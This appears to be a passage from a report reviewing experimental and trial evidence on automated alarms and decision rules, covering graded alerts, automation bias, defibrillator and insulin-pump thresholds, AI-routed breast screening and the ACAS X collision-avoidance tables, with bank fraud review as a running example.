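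Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals, and every eight seconds an alarm system judged whether a container of the finished product was faulty. Participants earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points for each needless repair or missed fault.

Half the participants had a single red alarm. The others had a graded system that gave the same number of alerts but divided them into red alarms and amber warnings. In 100 containers, it gave 16 red alarms, of which 14 were right, and 52 amber warnings. Half of each group could also open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. The participants responded as follows:

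| Response | Single alarm | Graded, red | Graded, amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when no picture was available | 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Opened the picture, when available | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Repaired without opening it, when available | 1% | 63% | 1% |

The graded system led to fewer wrong repair decisions only when participants had no picture to check. When they had the picture, the graded system still left them more time for their orders. Checking it took little effort and always gave the right answer. An investigator who has to telephone a customer has no such picture, so grades might help her more than they helped the participants who had one.

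### A stricter alarm beats a graded one

A later experiment at the same Berlin university compared graded alarms with a better single threshold. It used a similar plant, in which 30% of the containers were faulty, and gave participants no way to check the alarms. All the systems had a d′ of 1.7. The researchers randomly assigned 60 students to one of four, and analysed the results of 59:

| System | Chance that each kind of alert was right |
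|---|---|
| Single alarm, low threshold | 43% |
| Single alarm, high threshold | 69% |
| Two grades | 88%, 29% |
| Three grades | 88%, 50%, 18% |

Participants with the high-threshold alarm missed the fewest faults and had the highest combined d′. That alarm missed more faults than the others, but its users made up for this by responding to almost every alert it gave. Three grades led to a higher combined d′ than the low-threshold alarm, but two grades produced no statistically significant improvement.

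The payoffs help to explain this result. A needless repair and a missed fault each lowered the score by two points, so a repair was the better choice only when the probability of a fault was above one half. Users of the alarm that was right 43% of the time should therefore have ignored it, while users of the alarm that was right 69% of the time were correct to follow it every time.

The high-threshold alarm covered exactly the same containers as the top two of the three grades, so people with three grades could have done just as well by responding to those two and ignoring the third. Ten of the 14 ignored most of the weakest warnings, but only about half responded to nearly all the middle ones.

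Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing a well-chosen single threshold with a richer signal, and the single threshold performed better. That fits the theory, since every mistake carried the same penalty and participants could only repair a container or leave it alone. If some faults had been much more serious than others, participants with the three-grade signal could have repaired the serious ones at a lower probability of a fault.

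Other results are mixed. In a 1991 study by Shurtleff, people identified shapes as friends or foes better with four-stage and eight-stage systems than with a single alarm, but no graded system did significantly better than another. Wiczorek and Manzey report that Clark, Peyton and Bustamante found in 2009 that a graded system with a low first threshold was no better than a single alarm with a high one.

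Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, also found no advantage for graded alerts, in a task where people watched for conflicts between aircraft. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether this was a fair test, since the grades showed the distance between the aircraft rather than the chance that the alert was right. Colcombe's dissertation reports four experiments in which likelihood alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower threshold. Colcombe is an author of both works, so they may not be independent evidence.

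### Showing a confidence score

A grade is a coarse confidence score, and a system can also display the score itself. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested such a display with 56 psychology students steering a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An automated aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. Half the students also saw the aid's confidence.

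Showing students the aid's confidence score made no clear difference. Students who saw it followed the aid's turn recommendations 75% of the time, compared with 72% for those who didn't, and the ships passed at similar distances in both groups. When the aid was wrong, the rates were 61% and 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The scores may have been too similar to be useful:

| Difficulty of the turn | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right | Followed, both groups |
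|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

The aid's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%, but its stated confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%. A student who saw a confidence of 76% could not have known that recommendations at that level were always right. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against this display than against a well-calibrated one.

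It is also hard to say how much the students over-relied on the aid, because a "wrong" recommendation was not necessarily a dangerous one. The researchers defined the right turn by a score that combined safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. When students followed "wrong" recommendations, the ships passed 56 to 58 pixels apart on average, compared with only about 21 when they rejected them.

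Explaining the aid's reasoning may have helped more. In a separate experiment with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues told participants that the aid took navigation rules into account. When it correctly recommended a left turn, which went against the usual rule, participants followed it 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study. However, the researchers had also changed the aid so that it actually used the rules, and they had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

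People can also make poor use of an accurate aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present with help from an aid that gave both a verdict and its certainty. Although the aid had a d′ of 3, participants performed about as well as the least efficient models of combining two opinions predict. Pairs of people worked together far more efficiently. An investigator at the bank may therefore do much worse than the calculations for "review" suggest, even after seeing both the score and the verdict.

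### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments in 2007 to find out how reliable an aid must be to help. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, report that Wickens and Dixon put the limit at 70–75%. Below that, people may do worse with the aid than without it. One reason is that people continue to depend on such aids even when they would do better to ignore them, as Wickens and Colcombe note.

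The limit depends on how accurate the person is without the aid. An aid that is right 70% of the time could help someone who would otherwise guess, but would be of little use to someone who is already right 95% of the time. Overall reliability is also a poor measure of an aid's usefulness when the event to be detected is as rare as card fraud.

Zhang and colleagues asked 36 students to classify shapes as closer to a circle or to an ellipse. Each student made 1,200 judgements, some alone and some with an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. To test whether a correct suggestion made people more efficient, the researchers calculated a ratio based on response times with and without the aid. A ratio above 1 would mean a gain in efficiency, and a ratio of 1 would mean no change.

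Correct suggestions generally did not change efficiency, although the aid seemed to help with the harder shapes. Students were slower with the 50% aid than when they worked alone. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed aids of different reliability at random, and participants' performance depended less on how reliable the aid was.

Zhang and colleagues excluded four students from the first analysis because they got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82% aid misled them. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task. But these students may have relied on the aid most, so excluding them could make the results understate overreliance.

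People may do better with an aid than without it, yet still do worse than the aid alone. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which an aid offset some of the effects of time pressure, but people using it still did worse than the aid would have done alone. In such a case, adding human review makes decisions less accurate. Review may still be worthwhile if the person can be held to account or notices kinds of error the experiment did not include.

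### Following advice that is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to act on a computer's advice without weighing other evidence. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two studies in which people supervised a simulated life-support system and an aid diagnosed its faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants in one study and 75% in the other acted on it.

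Most of these participants had skipped at least one of the readings they needed to check the diagnosis. People who had seen the aid fail during training were less likely to skip the checks, which suggests that a bank could train its investigators on cases where the software is wrong.

Checking an aid's advice is not always enough, however. In their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that some people saw readings that contradicted the aid and discounted them, while others looked at the right reading but did not take it in. A log of which screens an investigator opened would therefore not prove that she had considered the evidence.

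In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail of an aircraft, and each location calls for a different response. Automated aids helped the pilots when the aids were right, but when the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying where the ice was.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey reviewed more than a dozen experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. When automation did more of the task, routine performance improved, but people were less aware of what was going on and did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over.

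The value of this exchange depends on how often the automation fails and how much a failure costs. If a higher level of automation saves the bank €2 on each routine case but adds €500 to the cost of each failure, it saves money overall only when the automation fails in fewer than about one case in 250. If the added cost is €50,000, the limit is about one in 25,000. This exchange is the best support in the laboratory research for making the degree of automation depend on the stakes, as a decision matrix can.

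Some results do not fit the pattern. Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students no aid, an aid that diagnosed faults, one that also recommended repairs, or one that carried out the repairs once the student confirmed them. Students with the last aid had more trouble when they returned to manual control, but they did not overrely on it more than students with the other two aids did on theirs.

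In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people who had used a system that acted unless they vetoed it were better at returning to manual control than people who had used one that only gave recommendations. The veto group had spent more time checking the system's diagnoses. But the two groups worked under different time pressure, so the veto may not have caused the difference.

### From the laboratory to the review queue

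People would probably be worse at catching rare errors than these experiments suggest. In the Berlin plant, 30% of the containers were faulty, and participants first practised on 100 containers with feedback after every decision. Someone who looked at 100 random European card payments would have only about a 1.5% chance of seeing a fraud. Software that flags suspicious payments raises that chance, but the investigator may still wait months to learn whether a decision was right.

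Most participants were students doing simple tasks for between 45 minutes and three hours. They had little time to become bored with a system that was nearly always right, or to develop the expertise of a fraud investigator. Their mistakes lost them a few points but had no consequences for other people, such as a delayed rent payment. A test of people who approve a coding agent's commands is closer to how companies now use automation.

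The case for graded information is strongest for people who have other work to do and cannot easily check an alarm. It is weaker when someone can choose a good single threshold and all mistakes are about equally serious. None of the experiments tested a full decision matrix, and in all of them a person could respond to the system's output. They therefore do not show how well a matrix would control a modern AI model that acts without approval.

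The experiments also had no opponent trying to exploit the people who answered the alarms. A thief who could trigger hundreds of weak alarms might teach the bank's investigators to ignore them before he made his real transfer. The cry-wolf results suggest that this could work, but a simulated machine produced the false alarms in those experiments.

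## Randomised trials in medicine

Some medical devices, such as implanted defibrillators and insulin pumps, act on a patient's body without waiting for anyone's approval. Researchers have compared the rules these devices follow by randomly assigning patients to different rules. A large breast-screening trial tested more limited automation, in which software set how many doctors read each image and the doctors chose what to do next.

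The defibrillators and pumps use a measurement (heart rate or glucose level) instead of a confidence score. The measurement can serve the same purpose because a more extreme reading means the patient is more likely to be in danger.

### Three ways to program a defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest, with one or more wires, called leads, running into the heart. It counts heartbeats and treats rhythms it classes as dangerous, either with a strong shock or by first trying antitachycardia pacing, a burst of weak pulses that may end a fast rhythm painlessly. The deadliest rhythm, ventricular fibrillation, stops the heart from pumping and kills within minutes. Ventricular tachycardia, another fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers, can be fatal or can end by itself. Exercise and disturbances in the upper chambers also make the heart race. Cardiologists call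 it inappropriate therapy when the device mistakenly treats those rhythms.

*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes the first step of the rule, which requires the heart rate to exceed a programmed rate for a programmed time. Physicians used to set both low. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they knew this caused more inappropriate shocks but thought rapid treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death.

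In 2012, Moss and colleagues published MADIT-RIT, a trial of three ways to program the device, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 1,500 patients were at high risk of a dangerous rhythm but had not yet had one. The programmings differed mainly in how long the device waited before treating a fast rhythm:

| Beats per minute | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | Record only | 60 seconds |
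| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The conventional and delayed programmings also checked the pattern of the rhythm at some rates. Moss and colleagues followed the patients for an average of 1.4 years:

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Had inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
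| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Both new programming methods cut inappropriate therapy by more than three quarters. The reduction in deaths was statistically significant for high-rate programming and just short of significance for delayed programming.

The delayed programming is a decision matrix based on rate and duration. It waits longest at the slowest rates, where a delay is least risky for the patient. The high-rate programming is close to a single threshold, since it treats any rhythm of at least 200 beats per minute after a short pause. The simpler rule had slightly better results, though the difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial found no sign that the matrix helped.

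The conventional programming, which did worst, was also a table of rates and waiting times, so the trial is much better evidence for changing the settings than for either form of rule. A fourth group, with a cut-off of 200 and a wait of 12 seconds, might have shown whether a longer wait adds any benefit once the cut-off is high enough.

Some patients might still need the matrix. If a patient's ventricular tachycardia stays at 180 beats per minute for an hour, the delayed programming treats it after a minute, but the high-rate programming never does. Such cases may be too rare to affect the averages in a trial of this size. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rates above 220. Only 1.9% had symptoms from an untreated ventricular rhythm between 170 and 220, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the programming. The registry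 had no comparison group, but it suggests a very simple rule is safe for most patients of this kind.

### Treatments that were correct but unnecessary

Surprisingly, fewer patients died when the device acted less. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the results, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), notes that "appropriate" treatments also fell, without an increase in adverse outcomes. Many of the slower ventricular rhythms had presumably ended without treatment. The summary also raises the possibility that antitachycardia pacing itself did harm, but describes the results as hypothesis-generating. Earlier work had not settled why mortality was lower, so Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues later looked for the cause in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*.

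A device can therefore identify a rhythm correctly and still be wrong to treat it. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* similarly argues that a successful treatment does not necessarily save a life. A device that ends a ventricular tachycardia has worked as designed, but the patient might have survived without treatment, so accuracy in recognising rhythms is a poor guide to where the threshold should be.

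Waiting is useful here because it does little harm at moderate heart rates and gives the device more information. Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes an editorial in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms, but expected patients to do better overall.

Researchers have also tested the waiting time by itself. In ADVANCE III, another randomised trial, the devices needed either 18 fast beats out of 24 or 30 out of 40 before they acted. According to *Optimal Strategies*, patients with the longer requirement had fewer inappropriate shocks and no higher risk of fainting. An earlier study, PREPARE, found that 9% of patients with more lenient programming received shocks in the first year, compared with 17% with ordinary programming. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric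 and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* explains that the PREPARE researchers took their comparison group from earlier trials instead of assigning patients at random, which makes the comparison weaker.

### An extra lead and a broken one

A device with a lead only in the heart's lower chambers cannot easily detect where a fast rhythm began. A dual-chamber device also has a lead in the upper chambers, which gives its rhythm-recognition software a second signal.

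*Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* uses data from OPTION, a trial of single-chamber and dual-chamber devices, to estimate what a higher cut-off would have done. In the single-chamber group, significantly fewer patients had inappropriate shocks if the researchers counted only shocks at 200 beats per minute or more, instead of 170 or more. In the dual-chamber group, the cut-off made no difference.

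This suggests that a second signal and a higher cut-off can partly replace each other. A device that recognises harmless rhythms can keep the low cut-off, while one that can't recognise them can avoid responding to many of them by ignoring slower rates. But the researchers did this analysis after the trial, by counting the shocks again without reprogramming any devices. The dual-chamber devices also had a better sensor, so their advantage isn't evidence that a matrix makes better use of the same information.

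Physicians have since adopted both approaches. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, a study of Japanese patients, describes the settings recommended after MADIT-RIT. At 170 beats per minute or more, the device could either wait 60 seconds before treating or only monitor. Above a cut-off between 200 and 250, it would deliver pacing and shocks. Physicians could choose whether to use rhythm-recognition software.

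Electrical noise is a harder problem for rules based on heart rate. A damaged lead can produce signals that the device mistakes for heartbeats at rates well above 250 a minute, so raising the cut-off from 170 to 200 would not help. All the device settings tested in MADIT-RIT would start treatment within 2.5 seconds of such a signal, because their delays are shortest at the highest rates.

A designer could add a check that doesn't depend on the suspect signal, such as measuring the lead's electrical resistance or recording the heartbeat between other electrodes. If that recording shows a normal heartbeat, the device could withhold the shock and raise an alarm. Such a check is a better argument for a matrix than the comparison of rates and waiting times, but MADIT-RIT did not test one.

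### An insulin pump with one cut-off

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose from rising too high, but too much insulin can lower it enough to cause seizures or a coma. Low glucose (hypoglycaemia) is especially dangerous when the patient is asleep at night. Many patients wear a pump that delivers insulin continuously, and a sensor that estimates their glucose level.

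Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested a pump that stops delivery by itself when the sensor reads 70 milligrams per decilitre or less. Delivery resumes after at most two hours. Patients could raise the cut-off to as much as 90, but in 96.9% of the stops it was 70. The trial, called ASPIRE In-Home, randomly assigned 247 patients with frequent low glucose at night to this pump or to one without automatic stopping, and followed them for three months:

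| | Automatic stop | No automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 121 | 126 |
| Low-glucose events per week, at night | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Share of night-time readings below 70 | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Patients with severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 4 |

The difference in severe events could be due to chance, but the reductions in the other two rows could not. Long-term average glucose, measured by a standard blood test, was almost the same in both groups. No patient developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition that too little insulin can cause.

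Both groups used the same type of glucose sensor, so a better sensor cannot explain the improvement. They also used similar amounts of insulin and tested their blood about equally often. Bergenstal and colleagues concluded that the automatic stop itself caused the improvement.

A single threshold worked here although the sensor was imprecise. Its readings differed from blood measurements by 13.6% on average, so a patient whose true level was 80 could easily get a reading below 70. The pump stopped an average of 0.77 times a night, or about 5.4 times a week, far more often than the other group had low-glucose events. The comparison is rough, because Bergenstal and colleagues counted an event only if the reading stayed at 65 or less for over 20 minutes and the patient did nothing to the pump. Evidence this weak would not be enough for a bank to freeze accounts, because the bank would soon lose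 customers over wrongly frozen ones.

The pump could stop insulin so readily because a mistaken stop did little harm. At night, 43% of the stops lasted less than five minutes, and only about 20% lasted the full two hours. Bergenstal and colleagues examined 1,438 of these two-hour stops. Two hours after delivery resumed, 26% of glucose readings were above 200 mg/dL, which is too high but rarely dangerous for a short time, and only 3.9% were below 70 mg/dL. The researchers did not know whether the patients had eaten in the meantime.

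The sensor that triggered the stops also measured whether they had worked, a weakness that matters for any automated rule. If it read 90 when the true glucose level was 60, the pump kept delivering insulin and the researchers recorded no hypoglycaemia. Medtronic, which makes the pump, sponsored the trial.

The comparison was between a threshold and no automatic action, so it doesn't show whether a more complex rule would have done better.

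### When the pump can also add insulin

Suppose two patients each have a glucose level of 100. One patient's level is stable, and the other's is falling by 2 every minute and will reach 70 in 15 minutes. A pump that uses only the current level responds to both in the same way. A closed-loop system also takes into account the trend and any insulin the patient has received that has not yet taken full effect. It can reduce, stop or increase delivery within dose limits.

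These limits matter because insulin cannot be removed once it is in the body. If the sensor wrongly shows 300, stopping delivery is wrong but fairly safe, whereas a large extra dose could be fatal. A pump that only stops insulin doesn't need most of the inputs that a pump must have before adding it.

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) compared a closed-loop system with an ordinary pump and sensor in a six-month trial that assigned two patients to the closed-loop group for each patient in the pump-and-sensor group. The closed-loop patients had glucose levels between 70 and 180 for 61% of the time before the trial and 71% during it. In the pump-and-sensor group, the share stayed at 59%. The closed-loop patients also spent less time below 70.

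Since the new system added both inputs and actions, the trial does not show how much each contributed. A follow-up trial published in 2020 came closer to separating them. Of 109 patients who had used the closed loop, about half kept it and the rest switched to a pump that stopped insulin when it predicted low glucose but could not give extra. After three months, the first group's glucose was in the target range about 68% of the time and the second group's about 60%. Hypoglycaemia was similarly low in both groups.

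So a cut-off on one predicted value was enough to prevent low glucose, and the more complex control helped mainly with high glucose, which a pump that only stops insulin cannot treat. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of the extra inputs. Researchers would have to compare two pumps with the same actions and dose limits, only one of which used those inputs.

Later studies have extended closed-loop control to other patients, but they don't answer this question. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* compares an automated pump with injections, so the groups differ in both how they receive insulin and whether its delivery is automated. *The Impact of Insulin Pump Therapy on Glycemic Regulation* followed children who used automated systems, without a randomised comparison group. It found no severe hypoglycaemia, and average time with glucose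 below 70 was between 2.5% and 3.2%. Those systems still stopped insulin as glucose approached a lower limit, so the more complex controllers kept the simple safeguard from ASPIRE.

### How many radiologists should read an image?

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally examine every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and can call the woman back for further tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial called MASAI, in which AI software scored mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored below 10, and two read each one that scored 10.

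The radiologists also saw the score and, for images scoring 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. The software flagged roughly the top 1% of images as extra high risk. Lång and colleagues told the radiologists to recall the women with flagged images unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The software did not recall or clear anyone by itself.

An early analysis, covering the first 80,000 women, shows how unevenly cancers were spread over the scores in the AI group:

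| Score | Women | Radiologists per image | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 |

These figures strongly support routing by score, because reading time is scarce and does the most good at the top score. If a second radiologist finds one more cancer for every ten that the first finds, a second reading of all the images with scores of 1 to 7 would find one extra cancer in about 50,000 readings. The rate would be about one in 2,100 for scores of 8 or 9, and about one in 150 for a score of 10.

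Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report results for the whole trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

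Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with nearly the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. These results did not show whether single reading had let dangerous cancers through. Researchers measure this by counting interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that condition.

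The breast cancer screening trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without it, which fits the "fewer missed cancer cases" reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But the confidence interval also allows for an increase of up to 18%, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the 12% reduction as non-significant.

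Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, since many were small invasive tumours, but some might never have harmed the patient. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, which makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely.

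### Routing, marks and the final decision

The routing rule explains nearly all of the reduction in readings. Suppose every woman in the AI group had one reading, and the 3,800 with a score of 10 and the 368 whose images got no score had a second. Adding two readings for each of the 2,023 joint meetings on difficult cases gives a total of 61,257. The actual total was 61,248.

The increase in cancers found is harder to explain, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores and the marks. Routing alone would probably have reduced detection, since one radiologist read most images instead of two. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to make radiologists more alert to high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. To separate these effects, a trial would need one group with the same routing but no marks or visible scores, and another with two readers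 who both saw the marks and scores.

MASAI's routing uses a single score with three cut-offs, one for the second reader, one for the marks and one for the extra-high-risk flag, so it is also not a decision matrix as defined here. The trial therefore supports matching effort to risk, but gives no evidence that the software needed a second input. The radiologists did use other information, and symptoms that women reported accounted for 169 of the recalls in the AI group.

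Their judgement made a large difference for the women with the highest risk scores. In the early analysis, the software flagged 490 women as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added 301 recalls and raised false alarms in the AI group by about half, unless some of the additional women had cancers that the radiologists missed. A threshold that was good enough for assigning a second reader would therefore have been a poor rule for recall.

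A similar problem could arise if nobody read the images with low risk scores. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimates the effect of skipping images with scores of 1 to 5, using past examinations that included an unusually large share of cancers. Radiologists would have had 54% fewer images to read but would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers that screening had found. In MASAI, one radiologist still read each low-risk image. Images that the software failed to score got the standard two readers, so a technical failure led to more scrutiny.

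### New conditions, but no opponents

None of these trials involved an adversary. A thief who discovers a bank's threshold can deliberately stay below it, whereas a patient's heart rate does not adapt to a device that ignores rates below 200 beats per minute. The success of a simple cut-off in MADIT-RIT or ASPIRE is therefore weak evidence that one would work against fraud.

The trials also provide little evidence about distribution shift. MASAI used one make of imaging machine, one version of one AI system, and radiologists at a single centre. Even so, only 7.2% of the images scored 10, although the manufacturer had calibrated the software to give each score to about a tenth of them. The researchers chose the cut-off for extra high risk based on the scores they observed in the screening population. A hospital that copied that cut-off without checking its own scores might flag a very different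 share of women. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's images so that researchers can test later versions of the software on them. Those tests would show the effect of an update but not of a different population.

Age is one source of shift for defibrillators. The review of inappropriate shocks in children and people born with heart disease draws on programming studies in adults. A healthy teenager's heart can reach about 200 beats per minute during hard exercise, so a cut-off that rarely causes false alarms during exercise in older patients may cause them in younger ones. The waiting time would not necessarily prevent this, because a race can last much longer than a minute.

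Even well-tested settings reach patients slowly. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* points out that people with devices programmed before the trials far outnumber those who receive new ones each year. The older devices keep their original thresholds until someone changes them.

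## Simulated encounters in aviation

Airliners carry equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Collisions are too rare for engineers to compare two versions of this equipment in service, so they run both through the same simulated encounters. They count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

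### TCAS II is already a table

The present system is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. At least 25,000 aircraft have it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. About once a second, TCAS II queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft, works out their distance and altitude, and estimates the time to closest approach.

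If another aircraft is close in both time and altitude, the pilots first hear a traffic advisory, which prompts them to look for it. If the danger grows, they hear a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "level off". The limits depend on the aircraft's own altitude. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the time limit for a traffic advisory ranges from 20 to 48 seconds, and the limit on altitude difference is 850 or 1,200 feet. Below about 1,000 feet above the ground, TCAS II gives no resolution advisories.

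*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS II picks an avoidance manoeuvre. The system calculates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds, and takes the direction that gives more separation. It then chooses the gentlest climb or descent rate that provides enough separation. TCAS II is a handwritten decision matrix, since its rule combines time, altitude difference and the aircraft's own altitude.

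Pilots normally carry out resolution advisories themselves, so most are not automated actions as defined here. On some Airbus aircraft, however, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. An unmanned aircraft also responded automatically in a 2014 test, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015).

TCAS II has a good safety record but gives many needless alerts. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports that more than 80% of them occur when the aircraft are safely and intentionally separated. In American data that Kochenderfer and colleagues present, about half came from aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically.

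### How ACAS X computes its advice

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed the successor, ACAS X, for the FAA. ACAS X looks up its advice in a precomputed table of expected costs.

*Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) details one version of a collision avoidance system, which describes an encounter by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until a possible near collision, and the advice already in force. Dividing each quantity into steps gives about 15 million possible states. For each state and action, a model gives the probability of every state that could come next, allowing for other aircraft that change course and pilots who respond early or late.

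The costs include:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near collision | 1 |
| Alert | 0.0025 |
| Reversal, such as from "climb" to "descend" | 0.008 |
| Demand for a faster climb or descent | 0.009 |

One near collision is therefore weighted as heavily as 400 alerts. If nothing else mattered, an alert would be worthwhile whenever it cut the chance of a near collision by more than 0.25 percentage points.

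The computer fills the table by *dynamic programming*, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. If J(s′) is the lowest expected cost from each state s′ one step later, the cost of taking action a in state s is

C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′),

where C is the immediate cost and T the probability of moving from s to s′. The lowest of these costs becomes J(s), and the computer moves back another step. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this took about ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

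### An encounter with two states

Suppose two aircraft will pass each other in 20 seconds. They are at either the same altitude or different altitudes, and the system can either give no alert or tell the pilot to climb. It chooses once now and once more in 10 seconds. If the aircraft are at the same altitude when they pass, there is a near collision.

With no alert, aircraft at the same altitude have a 50% chance of still being there 10 seconds later, and aircraft that are apart have a 0.1% chance of coming to the same altitude. A "climb" alert reduces these chances to 0.2% and zero. With the costs above, the table is:

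| Time left | Altitudes | Cost of no alert | Cost of "climb" | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Same | 0.5 | 0.0045 | Climb |
| 10 seconds | Apart | 0.001 | 0.0025 | No alert |
| 20 seconds | Same | 0.0028 | 0.0035 | No alert |
| 20 seconds | Apart | 0.0010 | 0.0035 | No alert |

In the third row, the penalty for waiting is 0.5 × 0.0045 + 0.5 × 0.001. Waiting is the better choice because the aircraft may separate on their own, and a later climb will almost certainly work if they don't. The real table also delays some alerts when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, which TCAS II does not do.

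In flight, the system is never certain of the state. Suppose that with 10 seconds left it estimates a 1% chance that the aircraft are at the same altitude. It weights the first two rows by 0.01 and 0.99, which gives a cost of 0.0060 for no alert and 0.0025 for "climb", so it tells the pilot to climb. A system that used only the most likely state would not issue an alert. According to Asmar and Kochenderfer, TCAS II relies on a single estimate of the most likely state.

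With two states and two actions, this computed table is equivalent to a probability threshold at each moment. With 10 seconds left, it alerts if the probability is above about 0.3%, and with 20 seconds left, it never alerts. The real table has many more states and about ten kinds of advice, so no single number could replace it.

### How much better is the computed table?

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested ACAS X on recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS II had given an alert. They also tested it on artificial encounters generated by a statistical model of American airspace, simulations of particular procedures such as parallel landings, and a set of unusually difficult cases. Asmar and Kochenderfer used 500,000 artificial encounters in which both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

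The 2015 Lincoln Laboratory document does give the often-quoted figures of 59% lower collision risk and 25% fewer disruptive alerts. However, it credits them only to "studies", without naming the encounters or the version of ACAS X. Other published results point the same way:

| Source | Reduction in collision risk | Reduction in alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | 47% | 40% |
| Asmar and Kochenderfer | 63% | 47% |
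| Rosenkrans, on a 2014 version | 40–60% | 30–40% |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | 59% | 25%, disruptive alerts only |

(Kochenderfer and colleagues also give 54% for the reduction in risk, but their underlying figures fit 46%.)

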